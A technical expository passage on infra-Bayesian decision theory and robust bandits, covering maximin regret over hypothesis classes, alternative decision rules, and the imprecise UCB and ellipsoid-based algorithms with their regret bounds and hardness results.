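The maximin benchmark is therefore easiest to justify where the alternatives fail, which is when there are very many arms, episodes are long or nature reacts to the learner. With few arms and an oblivious nature, Exp3 gives a stronger guarantee with no added drawback. In other cases, how much the learner gives up by using the maximin benchmark depends largely on the hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy observe that a learner with low maximin regret on a whole class also benefits when a more favourable hypothesis in that class is true.

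## Keeping learnable and unlearnable uncertainty apart

A learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each with its own maximin value, and faces two levels of uncertainty. It does not know which hypothesis is true, but it may eventually learn this from data. Even if it knew the true hypothesis, it would not know which distribution nature will pick from the credal set in the next round, and it may never learn that from data. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* describes nature as a malevolent deity bound by a law, and the agent has to learn the law.

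The designer decides which uncertainty belongs on which level. Suppose an arm's average reward is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the average is fixed, the designer can include one hypothesis for each value, and the agent will find the right one by pulling the arm. If the average varies within that range for reasons the agent cannot model, a single hypothesis with the whole interval as its credal set describes it better, and the agent has nothing more to learn.

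### What a merged worst case loses

An agent could ignore this distinction and guard against the worst case over everything it does not know. Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under H1, arm A always gives a reward of 0.9 and arm B always gives 0. Under H2, A always gives 0 and B always gives 0.1. One pull of either arm reveals which hypothesis is true, so all the uncertainty is learnable. The table compares three policies over 1,000 rounds.

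| Policy | Total under H1 | Total under H2 | Lowest total | Average under a 50–50 prior | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try A once, then commit to the better arm | 900 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 499.95 | 0.1 |
| Try B once, then commit to the better arm | 899.1 | 100 | 100 | 499.55 | 0.9 |
| Try B once; if it pays 0, play A 112 times, then B | 100.8 | 100 | 100 | 100.4 | 799.2 |

No policy can earn more than 100 under H2, so 100 is the best possible guarantee over both hypotheses. Both policies that open with B achieve it, so the merged rule rates them equal, although one of them stops playing an arm already known to pay 0.9. The rule even ranks the policy that stops above the policy that tries A first, even though the latter earns 799.2 more under H1 and 0.1 less under H2.

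If we add a hypothesis H3 under which both arms give zero reward, every policy's lowest total is 0, so the merged rule ranks all policies equally. Worst-case regret doesn't change, because every policy has zero regret under H3.

Merging the hypotheses round by round is even worse. If A's credal set allows any average reward from 0 to 0.9, B's allows any from 0 to 0.1, and the averages can change arbitrarily each round, then both arms have a lower expectation of 0 no matter how much the agent has observed.

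A close parallel in statistics is the choice between policies when even unlimited data would narrow a policy's effect only to a range. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) show that in a large class of these problems with normally distributed data, a decision-maker who maximises the lowest expected welfare can do no better than to ignore the data. Suppose, for example, that the old policy is worth exactly 0 and the new one may be harmful. Any rule that adopts the new policy after some results will sometimes adopt it when it is harmful, so the rule's lowest expected welfare is below 0, while never adopting the new policy guarantees 0. They find a different difficulty with minimax regret. When the range is wide enough, infinitely many rules are optimal, and all of them sometimes randomise.

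### Regret over a class of hypotheses

Let G_h(π) be the lowest expected total reward that policy π can receive over T rounds when nature obeys hypothesis h. If V_h is the maximin value of h per round, the policy's maximin regret under h is

R_h(π) = T·V_h − G_h(π)

This is never negative in a robust bandit, because nature can always hold the agent to V_h per round by choosing the worst distribution for whichever arm it plays. There are several ways to combine the regrets into one number for the class:

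- Worst-case regret is the largest R_h(π) over all hypotheses h.
- Bayes regret under a prior ζ over hypotheses is Σ ζ(h) R_h(π).
- Infra-Bayes regret, a generalisation that Kosoy has suggested, is the largest value of Σ ζ(h) R_h(π) over a credal set Z of priors.

If Z contains one prior, infra-Bayes regret is Bayes regret. If Z contains every prior, it is worst-case regret, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the example, suppose the agent will say only that H1 has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. The infra-Bayes regret is then 0.45 for trying B once and committing, and 399.6 for the quitting policy.

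Applying Z to regrets rather than rewards matters. The lowest average reward over all priors is the merged worst case again, which is 100 for both policies. The largest average regret over all priors is 0.9 for one policy and 799.2 for the other. Subtracting each hypothesis's own benchmark first prevents a hypothesis from dominating the comparison merely because its achievable rewards are low.

With a single prior, subtracting the benchmark doesn't change which policy is chosen. The average benchmark Σ ζ(h)·T·V_h is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest Bayes regret also has the highest Σ ζ(h) G_h(π). Such a policy is *infra-Bayes-optimal*.

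A bound on Bayes regret also limits the regret under each hypothesis. Bayes regret is the sum of the terms ζ(h)R_h(π), none of which is negative, so R_h(π) is at most the Bayes regret divided by the prior probability ζ(h). If the Bayes regret is 20, the regret is at most 40 under a hypothesis with prior probability 0.5. For a hypothesis with prior probability 0.01, the limit is 2,000, which is uninformative over 1,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1 because the regret can't exceed 1,000 anyway.

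The effect of the prior fades as the horizon grows. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* considers a countable class in which every hypothesis has positive prior probability. For such a class, the average Bayes regret tends to zero if and only if the average regret does so under each hypothesis. A class is *learnable* if some family of policies makes the average regret tend to zero under each hypothesis. An infra-Bayes-optimal agent therefore learns every such class that is learnable, because its Bayes regret cannot exceed that of the policies that learn it. But finding the optimal policy is usually intractable, so guarantees that hold for any policy with low regret are more useful in practice.

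The theory puts a prior over hypotheses, even though it is designed for agents that cannot assign probabilities to everything. Kosoy argues that the exact truth is outside the hypothesis class, but the class probably contains a useful coarse description of it. One could construct the prior by starting with one that favours simple exact models, which would be impossible to compute with, and replacing each model with a tractable hypothesis that leaves out some of its detail. The weights also have a practical interpretation that doesn't involve belief. A lower weight means that the agent tolerates more regret under that hypothesis, which suits complex hypotheses because they usually take longer to learn.

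### The mixture identity

An infra-Bayes-optimal agent averages over hypotheses and takes a minimum within each one. This combination is itself a worst case over a single set. Fix a policy, let K_h be the set of distributions over whole histories that nature can produce under h, and let f be the total reward. Then

Σ ζ(h) · min { E_P[f] : P in K_h } = min { E_Q[f] : Q in M }

where M contains every mixture Σ ζ(h)P_h with each P_h taken from K_h.

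The proof starts from the expected reward of any member Q of M, which is Σ ζ(h)E_{P_h}[f] because expectation is linear. P_h can be chosen separately for each hypothesis, so the sum is smallest when each term is smallest, and that minimum is the left-hand side. M is also convex, since mixing two of its members mixes the corresponding P_h, and each K_h is convex.

Suppose an arm pays 1 or 0 in a single round. One hypothesis puts the probability of a payment between 0.2 and 0.4, and another puts it between 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, M runs from 0.4 to 0.65, and its lower end is the average of 0.2 and 0.6. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calls this a classical mixture and contrasts it with a Knightian mixture, which is the unweighted union of the sets. The union's lower expectation is 0.2. An agent can nest the two operations,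 for example by averaging over several hypotheses that are themselves unions.

The identity makes the rule a case of Gamma-minimax. A state here consists of a hypothesis and a full plan for how nature will behave under it. Γ then contains every prior over states that gives the hypotheses their fixed probabilities ζ(h) and divides each hypothesis's probability in any way among the plans that hypothesis allows. Giacomini and Kitagawa's class for the policy maker had the same structure, with one prior for the effect measured in the experiment and every permitted prior for the effect in the new population.

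M has to describe whole histories. An agent that only reapplied the one-round interval from 0.4 to 0.65 in each round would still allow for 0.4 after a thousand rounds. By then, the frequency of payments would almost certainly have shown which hypothesis was true, since the probability of payment is at most 0.4 under one and at least 0.6 under the other. In M, each P_h follows the same hypothesis in every round, which makes learning possible.

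### Is the agent too pessimistic?

A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that the worst case is absurd: a person could die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but nobody plans the day around that. Kosoy replies that a hypothesis can cap the probability of a stroke, and that an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it cannot learn.

This does not require the agent to discard its pessimistic hypotheses, because several hypotheses can be true at once and a regret bound applies to each of them separately. If a learner's regret is at most R under every hypothesis in the class, its expected average reward is at least

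max { V_h : h true } − R/T

This is the benefit from more favourable hypotheses that Appel and Kosoy point out.

Suppose that arm B always pays 0.5. One hypothesis says that arm A pays at least 0.3 on average in every round, and a second says that it pays at least 0.7. The maximin value is 0.5 under the first hypothesis, from playing B, and 0.7 under the second, from playing A. Now take a learner whose regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 50 under each hypothesis. If A pays at least 0.7, both hypotheses are true and the learner must earn at least 650. If A pays only 0.3, the second hypothesis is false, but the learner must still earn at least 450.

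Merging the two hypotheses into a single worst case would lose the benefit of the better one. The guarantee of 0.3 allows everything that the guarantee of 0.7 allows, so their union is the weaker hypothesis. An agent that guarded against the union would play B forever and earn 500.

The objection still applies when the environment is favorable in a way that no hypothesis describes. If A actually yields 0.9, the learner above is still guaranteed only 650, because no hypothesis in its class guarantees more than 0.7. In general, an agent can have low regret and still forgo, in each round, about the difference between what it could have earned and the best value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

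*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows how strangely an agent can behave within that gap. To put numbers on its example, suppose that a bad observation gives the agent a loss of 3, and that one foolish action adds a loss of 1 whatever the agent observes. The agent's actions do not affect the observations. Each hypothesis limits the probability of a bad observation in any round. The agent plays the foolish action as long as good and bad observations strictly alternate, and never again once the pattern breaks.

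This policy has low regret under every such hypothesis. If the limit is well below 1, a long alternating run is very unlikely. If there is no limit, nature does more harm by producing a bad observation every round than by alternating. The agent loses 3 per round in the first case and an average of 2.5 in the second, 1.5 from the bad observations and 1 from the foolish action. But in a world where the observations happen to alternate, the agent plays the foolish action forever.

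Adding the hypothesis that every second observation is good solves the problem. Under this hypothesis the benchmark loses 1.5 and the policy loses 2.5, so the policy now has a regret of 1 per round.

The added hypothesis need not describe the world exactly. Suppose observations are bad in rounds whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and good in all others. No model with finitely many states reproduces this sequence, so a classical learner with only such models may have low regret on its whole class and still have a similar fault. An infra-Bayesian learner can use the hypothesis that observations are good in every round divisible by 4 or 9, with no restriction on the rest. This leaves two thirds of rounds unrestricted, so the benchmark loss is 2 per round. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so playing the foolish action throughout would lose about 1.82 + 1 =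 2.82 per round, which a learner with low regret under this hypothesis cannot do.

According to the essay, it is difficult to cover all unexplained good fortune with hypotheses of the form "the rest of the world lowers my reward by at most a given amount on average", because the averaging period is hard to choose. If the period is a fixed number of rounds, a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations eventually violates every useful limit. If it is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis changes with the horizon, which can destroy learnability. For example, one such hypothesis is that a hot stove can burn the agent only half as many times as there are rounds in its life, and will turn things to gold after that. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

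Optimality under a prior does not remove the problem either. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise that the foolish action will bring a reward later. If the only hypotheses with much weight that require such messages also require nature to deliver the reward, the agent will comply. It reasons that an unconstrained nature would have produced bad observations instead of messages. When the reward does not arrive, a new message can promise a larger one at a later date. This failure depends on a contrived prior, and a prior that favoured simple hypotheses might avoid it, but the essay does not prove that it would. It describes the general guarantees available so far as "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones.

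### Can another rule replace the worst case?

An agent could keep the two levels and still evaluate each credal set by something other than its minimum. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms are one reason to use the minimum. Kosoy has proposed testing an alternative rule by whether an agent could learn under it.

The test works as follows. Fix a hypothesis, a policy and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Pick a round at random, giving round n (counted from zero) the probability (1 − γ)γⁿ, and record what happens in the k rounds that start there. Because nature has some freedom, the result is a credal set Θ of distributions over k-round stretches. A decision rule is a continuous function D that gives every such set a score, and the agent seeks the policy with the highest score. Under maximin with reward r,

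D(Θ) = min { E_θ[r] : θ in Θ }

A class is learnable under D if there are policies, one for each γ, whose scores approach the best possible score under every hypothesis in the class as γ approaches 1. The closer γ is to 1, the further into the future the agent cares about.

Maximin is learnable for a large class of hypotheses with finitely many states, provided the agent can always get from any state to any other. Kosoy reports that alpha-maxmin, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expectations, is also learnable. Any rule under which enlarging a credal set never lowers its score is apparently learnable too. But adding the worst case for one reward to the worst case for another gives a rule that is not learnable in general.

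A small example shows why. Suppose a self-driving car earns points for speed and for safety, and its rule adds the lowest expected speed to the lowest expected safety. Route B always gives 0.3 points of each, for a score of 0.6. The class contains three hypotheses about route A:

- "Fast": A always gives 1 point for speed and none for safety.
- "Safe": A always gives 1 point for safety and none for speed.
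- "Either": nature chooses between these two results in each round.

No policy can learn all three hypotheses. Always taking A scores 1 under "fast" and 1 under "safe", but 0 under "either", where the lowest speed and the lowest safety are both 0. To learn "fast", the car must settle on A when A keeps giving speed, and to learn "safe", it must settle on A when A keeps giving safety. But under "either", nature can imitate "fast", leaving the car with almost no safety, or imitate "safe", leaving it with almost no speed. Both minima are therefore close to 0, and so is the car's score under "either", even though the car only ever experiences one of these behaviours. Always taking B would have scored 0.6.

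So the test does exclude some plausible rules. It does not exclude alpha-maxmin, but that matters less over many rounds than in a single choice. Suppose arm A may pay anything from 0 to 1 and arm B always pays 0.6. With α = 0.3, alpha-maxmin values A at 0.7 and would choose it in a single round, while maxmin would choose B. Over many rounds, a policy that starts with A and moves to B if A pays too little can do nearly as well as possible in both the best case and the worst, so it scores almost 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. In any robust bandit with finitely many arms, Exp3 nearly achieves both the highest possible best-case payoff and the highest possible worst-case payoff. If α is strictly between 0 and 1, any other policy that nearly maximises the alpha-maxmin score must do so too, so its average maximin regret is also small.

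Even for a single choice, Kosoy shows that maximin on a smaller credal set can reproduce alpha-maxmin. In the earlier example, f pays 10 in state 1, g pays 8 in state 2, h pays 4 in either state, and the probability p of state 1 is between 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, alpha-maxmin chooses f, whose best case is p = 0.7. Averaging each p in the interval with 0.7 gives a new interval from 0.45 to 0.7. The lower expectations there are 4.5 for f, 2.4 for g and 4 for h, so maximin also chooses f. The construction works in general because the distribution mixed in is the chosen act's best case. That act's lower expectation on the smaller set therefore equals its alpha-maxmin value, while no other act's lower expectation exceeds its own alpha-maxmin value. But building the smaller set requires knowing what alpha-maxmin chose, so the reduction can only describe a choice already made.

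Rules that never penalise a larger credal set are a clearer alternative to maximin. The simplest such rule scores each policy by its best case. It is easy to learn under, but it lets the agent play A for ever even when A yields no reward, because A's best case is still 1. Learnability alone is therefore not enough reason to choose maximin. The designer must also want a guarantee on the reward the agent will actually get whenever a hypothesis is true, which low maximin regret provides.

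Kosoy leaves open whether any continuous rules are learnable other than alpha-maxmin, which includes maximin as a special case, and the rules that never penalise a larger credal set. If there are none, maximin would have a justification based on learning, which the older axiom systems do not address. The result would cover only rules that score each policy's credal set by itself. It would exclude minimax expected regret, which also depends on the other available options, and the smooth ambiguity model, which needs a prior over the distributions in the set.

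## Algorithms that learn an unknown credal set

Low maximin regret is a useful target only if some algorithm can achieve it. Exp3 achieves it without any hypotheses when there are a few arms. A learner with thousands of arms, or infinitely many, cannot try them all, so it needs hypotheses under which an outcome on one arm is evidence about others.

### The robust bandit protocol

A robust bandit has a set X of arms, a set D of outcomes, a class H of hypotheses and a reward function r(x, y). The learner knows all four. Nature fixes a true hypothesis h* in H, which the learner does not know. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

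1. The learner picks an arm x_t.
2. Nature picks any distribution P_t from the credal set h*(x_t).
3. The learner sees an outcome y_t drawn from P_t.
4. The learner collects the reward r(x_t, y_t).

Let v*(x) be the lower expectation of reward for arm x under h*, and V* the highest of these values. The maximin regret is

R_T = T·V* − E[ Σ r(x_t, y_t) ]

The learner need not recover the whole credal set. If nature never uses some part of it, no amount of data will reveal that part, and the learner loses nothing by not knowing it. Kosoy calls the uncertainty that nature controls irreducible.

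Other fields have studied parts of this model. A *smoothed adversary*, for example, may choose any distribution that is not too concentrated. These distributions also form a credal set, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner knows the set in advance and that regret is measured against the best hypothesis in hindsight. In *partial monitoring*, the learner sees a signal that may not reveal its reward, and regret is measured against the best action for the actual environment or in hindsight.

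### Traffic lights and a triangle

In Kosoy's traffic-light example, a stochastic bandit algorithm would need a fixed distribution of traffic for each setting of the lights, but drivers' choices depend on things the city does not model. An adversarial bandit algorithm does not need a fixed distribution, but it needs either few settings or a reward that varies with them in some regular way, and the city has neither. Both kinds of algorithm are also unable to use what the city does know, such as the average number of trips that leave a neighbourhood.

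In a much smaller version, a driver goes to the beach, goes to the cinema or stays at home each evening, with probabilities b, c and s. These add up to 1, so each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes. The city gives the beach road a share x of the green time. The reward is x if the driver goes to the beach, 1 − x if the driver goes to the cinema, and 0 otherwise.

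Suppose there are two hypotheses. Under h₁, the driver is as likely to go to the cinema as to stay at home, so c = s. Under h₂, the driver is as likely to go to the beach as to stay at home, so b = s. Each hypothesis is a line segment from one corner of the triangle to the middle of the opposite side.

The expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum over a line segment is at one of the ends. One end of h₁ is a trip to the beach with probability 1, which gives an expected reward of x. The other is an even chance of the cinema or home, which gives (1 − x)/2. The smaller of the two is largest when x = (1 − x)/2, so the best arm is x = 1/3, with a guaranteed expected reward of 1/3. By symmetry, the best arm under h₂ is x = 2/3, which also guarantees 1/3.

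| Share of green time for the beach road | Guarantee under h₁ | Guarantee under h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The two lines cross at the centre of the triangle, where all three probabilities are 1/3. If nature always plays the centre, the city can never rule out either hypothesis, because both are true. But every arm then earns 1/3 on average, so the city's choice of arm doesn't affect its average earnings.

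### Hypotheses as equations

Both hypotheses in the triangle are linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Kosoy's linear setting extends this to many dimensions. An outcome y is a vector, for instance a list of traffic counts, and the reward is a known function of the arm and the outcome. In the simplest case, which Kosoy and Pathak study, a hypothesis consists of matrices B and C and a vector d, and allows every distribution whose mean outcome m satisfies

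Cm + Bx + d = 0

The equation depends on the arm x. For example, a longer green light might raise the total number of trips, while nature still decides how those trips divide. Kosoy writes the general constraint as F(x, z, m) = 0, where z lists the unknown parameters of the hypothesis. F must be linear in z and in m separately, but can depend on x in any continuous way.

This setting is interesting only when the learner observes more than its reward. If the outcome is the reward alone, a linear equation either fixes the mean reward, which leaves nature no freedom over it, or doesn't constrain it, which leaves the learner nothing to learn. Hypotheses between these extremes would require inequalities, such as "this arm's mean reward is at least 0.6".

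Kosoy warns that inequalities of that kind often make learning very slow when there are many arms. For example, suppose the arms are the unit vectors in 100 dimensions. Each hypothesis has a hidden unit vector θ and guarantees that arm x gives an average reward of at least θ·x, so the arm x = θ guarantees an average of 1. Suppose also that nature gives a reward of exactly 1/2 on every arm where θ·x is at most 1/2, and θ·x on the others. Until the learner tries an arm within 60 degrees of θ, it sees 1/2 every time and learns only that θ is not within 60 degrees of any arm it has tried. The arms within 60 degrees of θ make up less than one three-millionth of the sphere. If nature draws θ at random, the learner has at most a one in three chance of finding one of them in a million rounds, and until it does, its reward in every round is 1/2 less than the guaranteed average of 1.

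If the hypothesis were that arm x pays exactly θ·x, without noise, pulling 100 perpendicular arms would determine θ. The learner can discard far more hypotheses when they are equations than when they are lower limits, because a payoff higher than predicted refutes only an equation. With richer outcomes, the designer can use an equation and still leave nature free. For example, the equation c = s is easy to test and guarantees 1/3 at the right arm.

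### Imprecise UCB

Kosoy's algorithm, imprecise UCB, rests on the same principle as ordinary UCB, *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. The learner acts as if the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out were true. It works in cycles:

1. Keep a *confidence set* of the hypotheses that are still consistent with the data. At first this is the whole class.
2. Choose the hypothesis in the confidence set with the highest maximin value, and take the arm that achieves it.
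3. Play this arm repeatedly and average the outcomes. Stop when the average is further from what the chosen hypothesis allows than noise can explain.
4. Remove the hypotheses that the average contradicts, and return to step 2.

The learner repeats the arm because nature may pick a different distribution every round. As long as the arm stays the same, the means of these distributions all belong to the same convex set, so their average does too. The average observed outcome differs from this average only by noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n over n rounds.

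In the triangle, both hypotheses have the value 1/3, so suppose the city starts with h₁ and plays x = 1/3. Let c and s now be the observed shares of cinema trips and evenings at home. The average reward is b/3 + 2c/3, and since b = 1 − c − s, this equals

1/3 + (c − s)/3

Under h₁, the city was guaranteed 1/3. The shortfall therefore equals one third of the amount by which the data violate c = s, so the city can lose money only if it also collects evidence against h₁.

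Suppose the city rejects h₁ when the difference between c and s exceeds 6.18/√n. Then the chance of wrongly rejecting a true h₁ at any time in 10,000 rounds is less than one in 10,000. If h₂ is true and nature always makes the worst choice for the city, c is near 0 and s is near 1/2, so the city changes arms after about 153 rounds, having lost about 25. Nature can do more damage by staying close to the centre and keeping the difference just below the threshold, but the total loss is then at most (6.18/3)√n, which is 206 after 10,000 rounds, against a benchmark of 3,333.

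The general proof has the same structure. Let V_h be the value of the chosen hypothesis h. While the average outcome is within a distance of order 1/√n of what h allows, the average reward is at least V_h minus a multiple of 1/√n. With high probability, the true hypothesis is still in the confidence set, so V_h is at least V*. A cycle of n rounds therefore has regret at most of order √n. The total regret over J cycles is at most of order √(JT), because the sum of the square roots of the cycle lengths is largest when the lengths are equal.

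The last step is to bound the number of cycles. Given an average outcome ȳ, the constraint requires F(x, z, ȳ) to be nearly zero. Because F is linear in z, this confines z to a thin slab between parallel planes. If the rejected hypothesis lies well outside the slab, the confidence set becomes much thinner in at least one direction. In a space of fixed dimension, this can happen only a limited number of times before the set is too thin to matter, and that number grows logarithmically with T.

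### The upper bound and its parameters

Kosoy proves that the regret of imprecise UCB is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The multiplier depends on the range of the rewards, the dimension of z, the number of equations, and two geometric parameters, S and R. Appel and Kosoy later improved the dependence on the dimensions.

S is the sine of the angle at which the constraint meets the edge of the outcome set. Suppose the outcome set is a disc of radius 1 and the constraint is a straight line across it. Nature can put the mean outcome anywhere on the segment of the line inside the disc, and S is half the length of that segment. A line through the centre has S = 1, and moving it by 0.01 barely moves the ends of its segment. A line 0.99 from the centre has S of about 0.14, and moving it outwards by 0.01 shrinks its segment to a single point, so each end moves by about 0.14. When S is small,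 a small error about the constraint therefore leads to a large error about nature's worst option. Kosoy and Pathak make this precise for balls. An outcome at distance δ from the plane that the equations define is within (1 + 1/S)δ of the outcomes that the hypothesis allows. They exclude hypotheses whose S is below a fixed cutoff.

R is a scale. Roughly, it measures how far an outcome can be from the allowed ones when it violates the equations by only a small amount. Suppose the outcome is a reward of 0 or 1, the arms are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the mean reward m satisfies

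[(x − θ)² + ε²]·m = ε²

The unknowns enter only through θ and θ², so this is a linear problem with two unknown coefficients. But the mean reward is 1 at x = θ and almost 0 elsewhere if ε is small. A reward of 0 at x = θ would violate the equation by only ε².

If nature draws θ uniformly at random, then until the first success, each pull succeeds with probability at most πε, whatever the learner does. A learner will more likely than not have earned nothing after 150 rounds when ε = 0.001, and after 150,000 rounds when ε = 0.000001. Both problems have the same number of unknowns, so no bound that depended on dimension alone could be correct.

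### Lower bounds, and when regret is logarithmic

Kosoy also proves lower bounds in special cases that isolate the dimension, S and R.

The dependence on dimension is the easiest to explain, because ordinary stochastic linear bandits are a special case of the linear setting. In those bandits the mean reward m of arm x is θ·x for an unknown vector θ. Kosoy and Pathak write this as a robust bandit whose outcome is the reward itself and whose equation is m − θ·x = 0. Every learner has regret of order at least √T on such problems, so the rate in Kosoy's upper bound cannot be improved in general. More dimensions make the problem harder because the learner has to divide its effort among them. If each of 100 coordinates of θ is a small number of unknown sign, a learner that tests them all equally gets a hundredth of its information about each.

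When there is a positive gap between good and bad arms, the regret can be much smaller, and Kosoy gives a bound that grows only logarithmically with T. In the simplest case, every suboptimal arm falls short of V* by at least g on average, whatever nature does. A cycle of n rounds on such an arm then adds at least gn to the regret. But the cycle argument limits the regret from a cycle to a multiple of √n, so the cycle has to end early. If g is 0.1 and the limit is 2√n, a bad cycle lasts at most 400 rounds and adds at most 40 to the regret. The number of cycles is logarithmic in T, so the total regret is too.

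A gap between the arms' guarantees does not by itself rule out a loss of order √T. In the triangle, the wrong arm guarantees only half as much as the right one, but nature can still cause such a loss against any algorithm by staying near the centre, where the two hypotheses are almost impossible to tell apart. Nature then does only a small part of the harm it could do in each round, but this keeps the learner uncertain for longer.

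### Growing an ellipsoid

Imprecise UCB needs few observations, but step 2 may take a lot of computation because it searches all remaining hypotheses and all arms for the highest worst-case value. According to the forum post *linear infra bayesian bandits*, there was no computationally efficient algorithm for the robust problem at the time, probably because nobody had got around to finding one. The post says the work is useful mainly as a test, in a toy model, of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impractical amount of data.

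Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for the special case in which the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both Euclidean balls, the reward is linear, and the arm affects the equations only by shifting them. A learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description, and its regret is at most a polynomial in that size times T^(1−α) for some fixed α > 0. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a learner could postpone slow calculations until enough rounds had passed for their running time to be polynomial in the number of rounds.

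For each arm x and mean outcome m, their algorithms form the vector w = (1, x, m). The vectors that satisfy the equations lie in a linear subspace L, and learning L is enough to play well. Without noise, the learner could start with no directions and add one whenever it saw an outcome outside the space it knew. Because each average is noisy, it instead keeps an ellipsoid and stretches it towards new averages. Imprecise UCB shrinks a set of possible hypotheses, while this method grows a set of possible outcomes. It is still optimistic, because a smaller set of possible outcomes makes each arm's worst case look better.

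The warm-up algorithm works in blocks of n rounds and plays one arm throughout each block. A matrix V describes the ellipsoid, which contains the vectors w with

p(w) = wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1

The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. Every vector (1, x, m) has length at least 1, so no outcome of any arm is inside yet. If some arm has no outcome in the ellipsoid, the learner plays such an arm to learn about it. Otherwise it plays the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best. After each full block, it computes the average outcome and the corresponding vector w̄. If w̄ is outside the ellipsoid, the learner replaces V with V + w̄w̄ᵀ, which stretches the ellipsoid to include w̄.

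Three lemmas give the regret:

- **The ellipsoid stays close to the truth.** With high probability, every point in it is within a distance of order 1/√n of L, up to logarithms, because averages over n rounds have about that much noise.
- **Outcomes close to L are nearly as good as promised.** If w is at distance δ from L, the reward is at least v*(x) − Gδ. The constant G is proportional to 1 + 1/S and to the size of the outcome's coefficients in the reward.
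- **There are few updates.** Each one more than doubles the determinant of V, while the vectors that the learner adds have limited length. With q coordinates in w, there can be at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) updates.

In a block without an update, the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, so the average reward is within order 1/√n of V* and the total regret is of order √n. A block with an update can have regret of order n, but there are only about log n such blocks. Over all T/n blocks, the regret is therefore of order n log n + T/√n. Setting n = T^(2/3) gives a bound of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

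### From T^(2/3) to √T

The warm-up wastes time by finishing every block, even when the first few outcomes already show that the arm is disappointing. Imprecise UCB avoided this by ending a cycle as soon as it had enough evidence. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm does something similar with a new score for each arm:

U(x) = min over all outcomes y in D of { r(x, y) + λ·p(1, x, y) }

Nature may now choose any outcome, but outcomes unlike what the learner has seen incur a penalty. The formula has the same form as the one for variational preferences, which also replace a hard constraint with a penalty. Here the penalty decreases along directions the learner has already observed, because each update to V lowers p there.

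The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome after every round. It ends the block when n·p(1, x, ȳ) reaches 1, where n is the number of rounds in the block so far, and then adds n·w̄w̄ᵀ to V. A block can end after a few rounds if the average is very surprising, or last for thousands if the arm behaves as expected.

The regret of a block of n rounds is at most of order λ + n/λ, up to logarithms. The number of blocks is again logarithmic, because each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V. Total regret is therefore at most of order λ log T + T/λ, up to logarithms. Setting λ = √T gives a bound of order √T up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The learner does not need to know S.

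These statements describe rates, but the paper also gives an explicit bound with large constants. With two-dimensional arms and outcomes, S = 1 and a reward equal to one coordinate of the outcome, that bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 200 billion rounds. The algorithm may do far better than its proof guarantees, but the paper contains no experiments to test this.

Finding the best arm means maximising a minimum. For a fixed arm x, the inner minimum is a convex problem, and duality turns it into a maximum over an auxiliary vector z, so the learner can maximise over x and z together. This joint problem is not concave, because it contains products of the coordinates of x and z. But it can be written with only six quadratic constraints in any dimension, and a theorem by Daniel Bienstock gives a polynomial-time method for any fixed number of such constraints. The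 method's answer is approximate, and the error adds at most 1 to the total regret.

Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used their notes to improve it to √T. AI models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, and the two researchers revised those proofs over many rounds. The paper dates from October 2026, so other specialists have had little time to check it.

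### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of their setting have no efficient learner unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly by a randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone expects.

Most of the proofs rely on learning being at least as hard as *planning*, which means finding the best arm when the hypothesis is already known. An efficient learner could be used as a planner by running it in a simulation where nature always gives the worst outcome that the known hypothesis allows, then picking the arm it chose in a random round. If the learner's average regret in the simulation is small, that arm is probably close to optimal.

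**Outcomes in a simplex.** Replacing the outcome ball with a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) makes planning NP-hard. The proof encodes MAX-CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For three points that are all joined to one another, this largest cut has two edges. Each arm assigns a number to every edge, and these determine a number t_i for every point i. Nature must choose non-negative quantities p_i and q_i with p_i − q_i = t_i, and the reward is the sum of all of them. Nature minimises the reward by setting one of each pair to zero, so point i contributes |t_i|. The best arm maximises the sum of these absolute values, which amounts to choosing a plus or minus sign for each of the n points, with 2ⁿ possible choices. The signs divide the points into two groups, and the value of the best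 arm is proportional to the square root of the number of edges in the largest cut.

This result is unwelcome in practice because the distribution of any outcome that falls into one of k categories is a point in a simplex, as with the driver's three destinations. Three categories cause no difficulty, but the theorem rules out a method that stays efficient for every problem of this form as k grows.

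**Arms in a polytope.** For outcomes in a ball and arms in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ, Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the best arm maximises the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the edges of a graph. This function is convex, so it has a maximum at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is 1 or −1. Each corner divides the graph's vertices into two groups. An edge between the groups contributes 4 and any other edge contributes 0, so the best corner is again a largest cut. The cube has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. If the arms form a simplex, the learner can run Exp3 on its corners because there are few of them.

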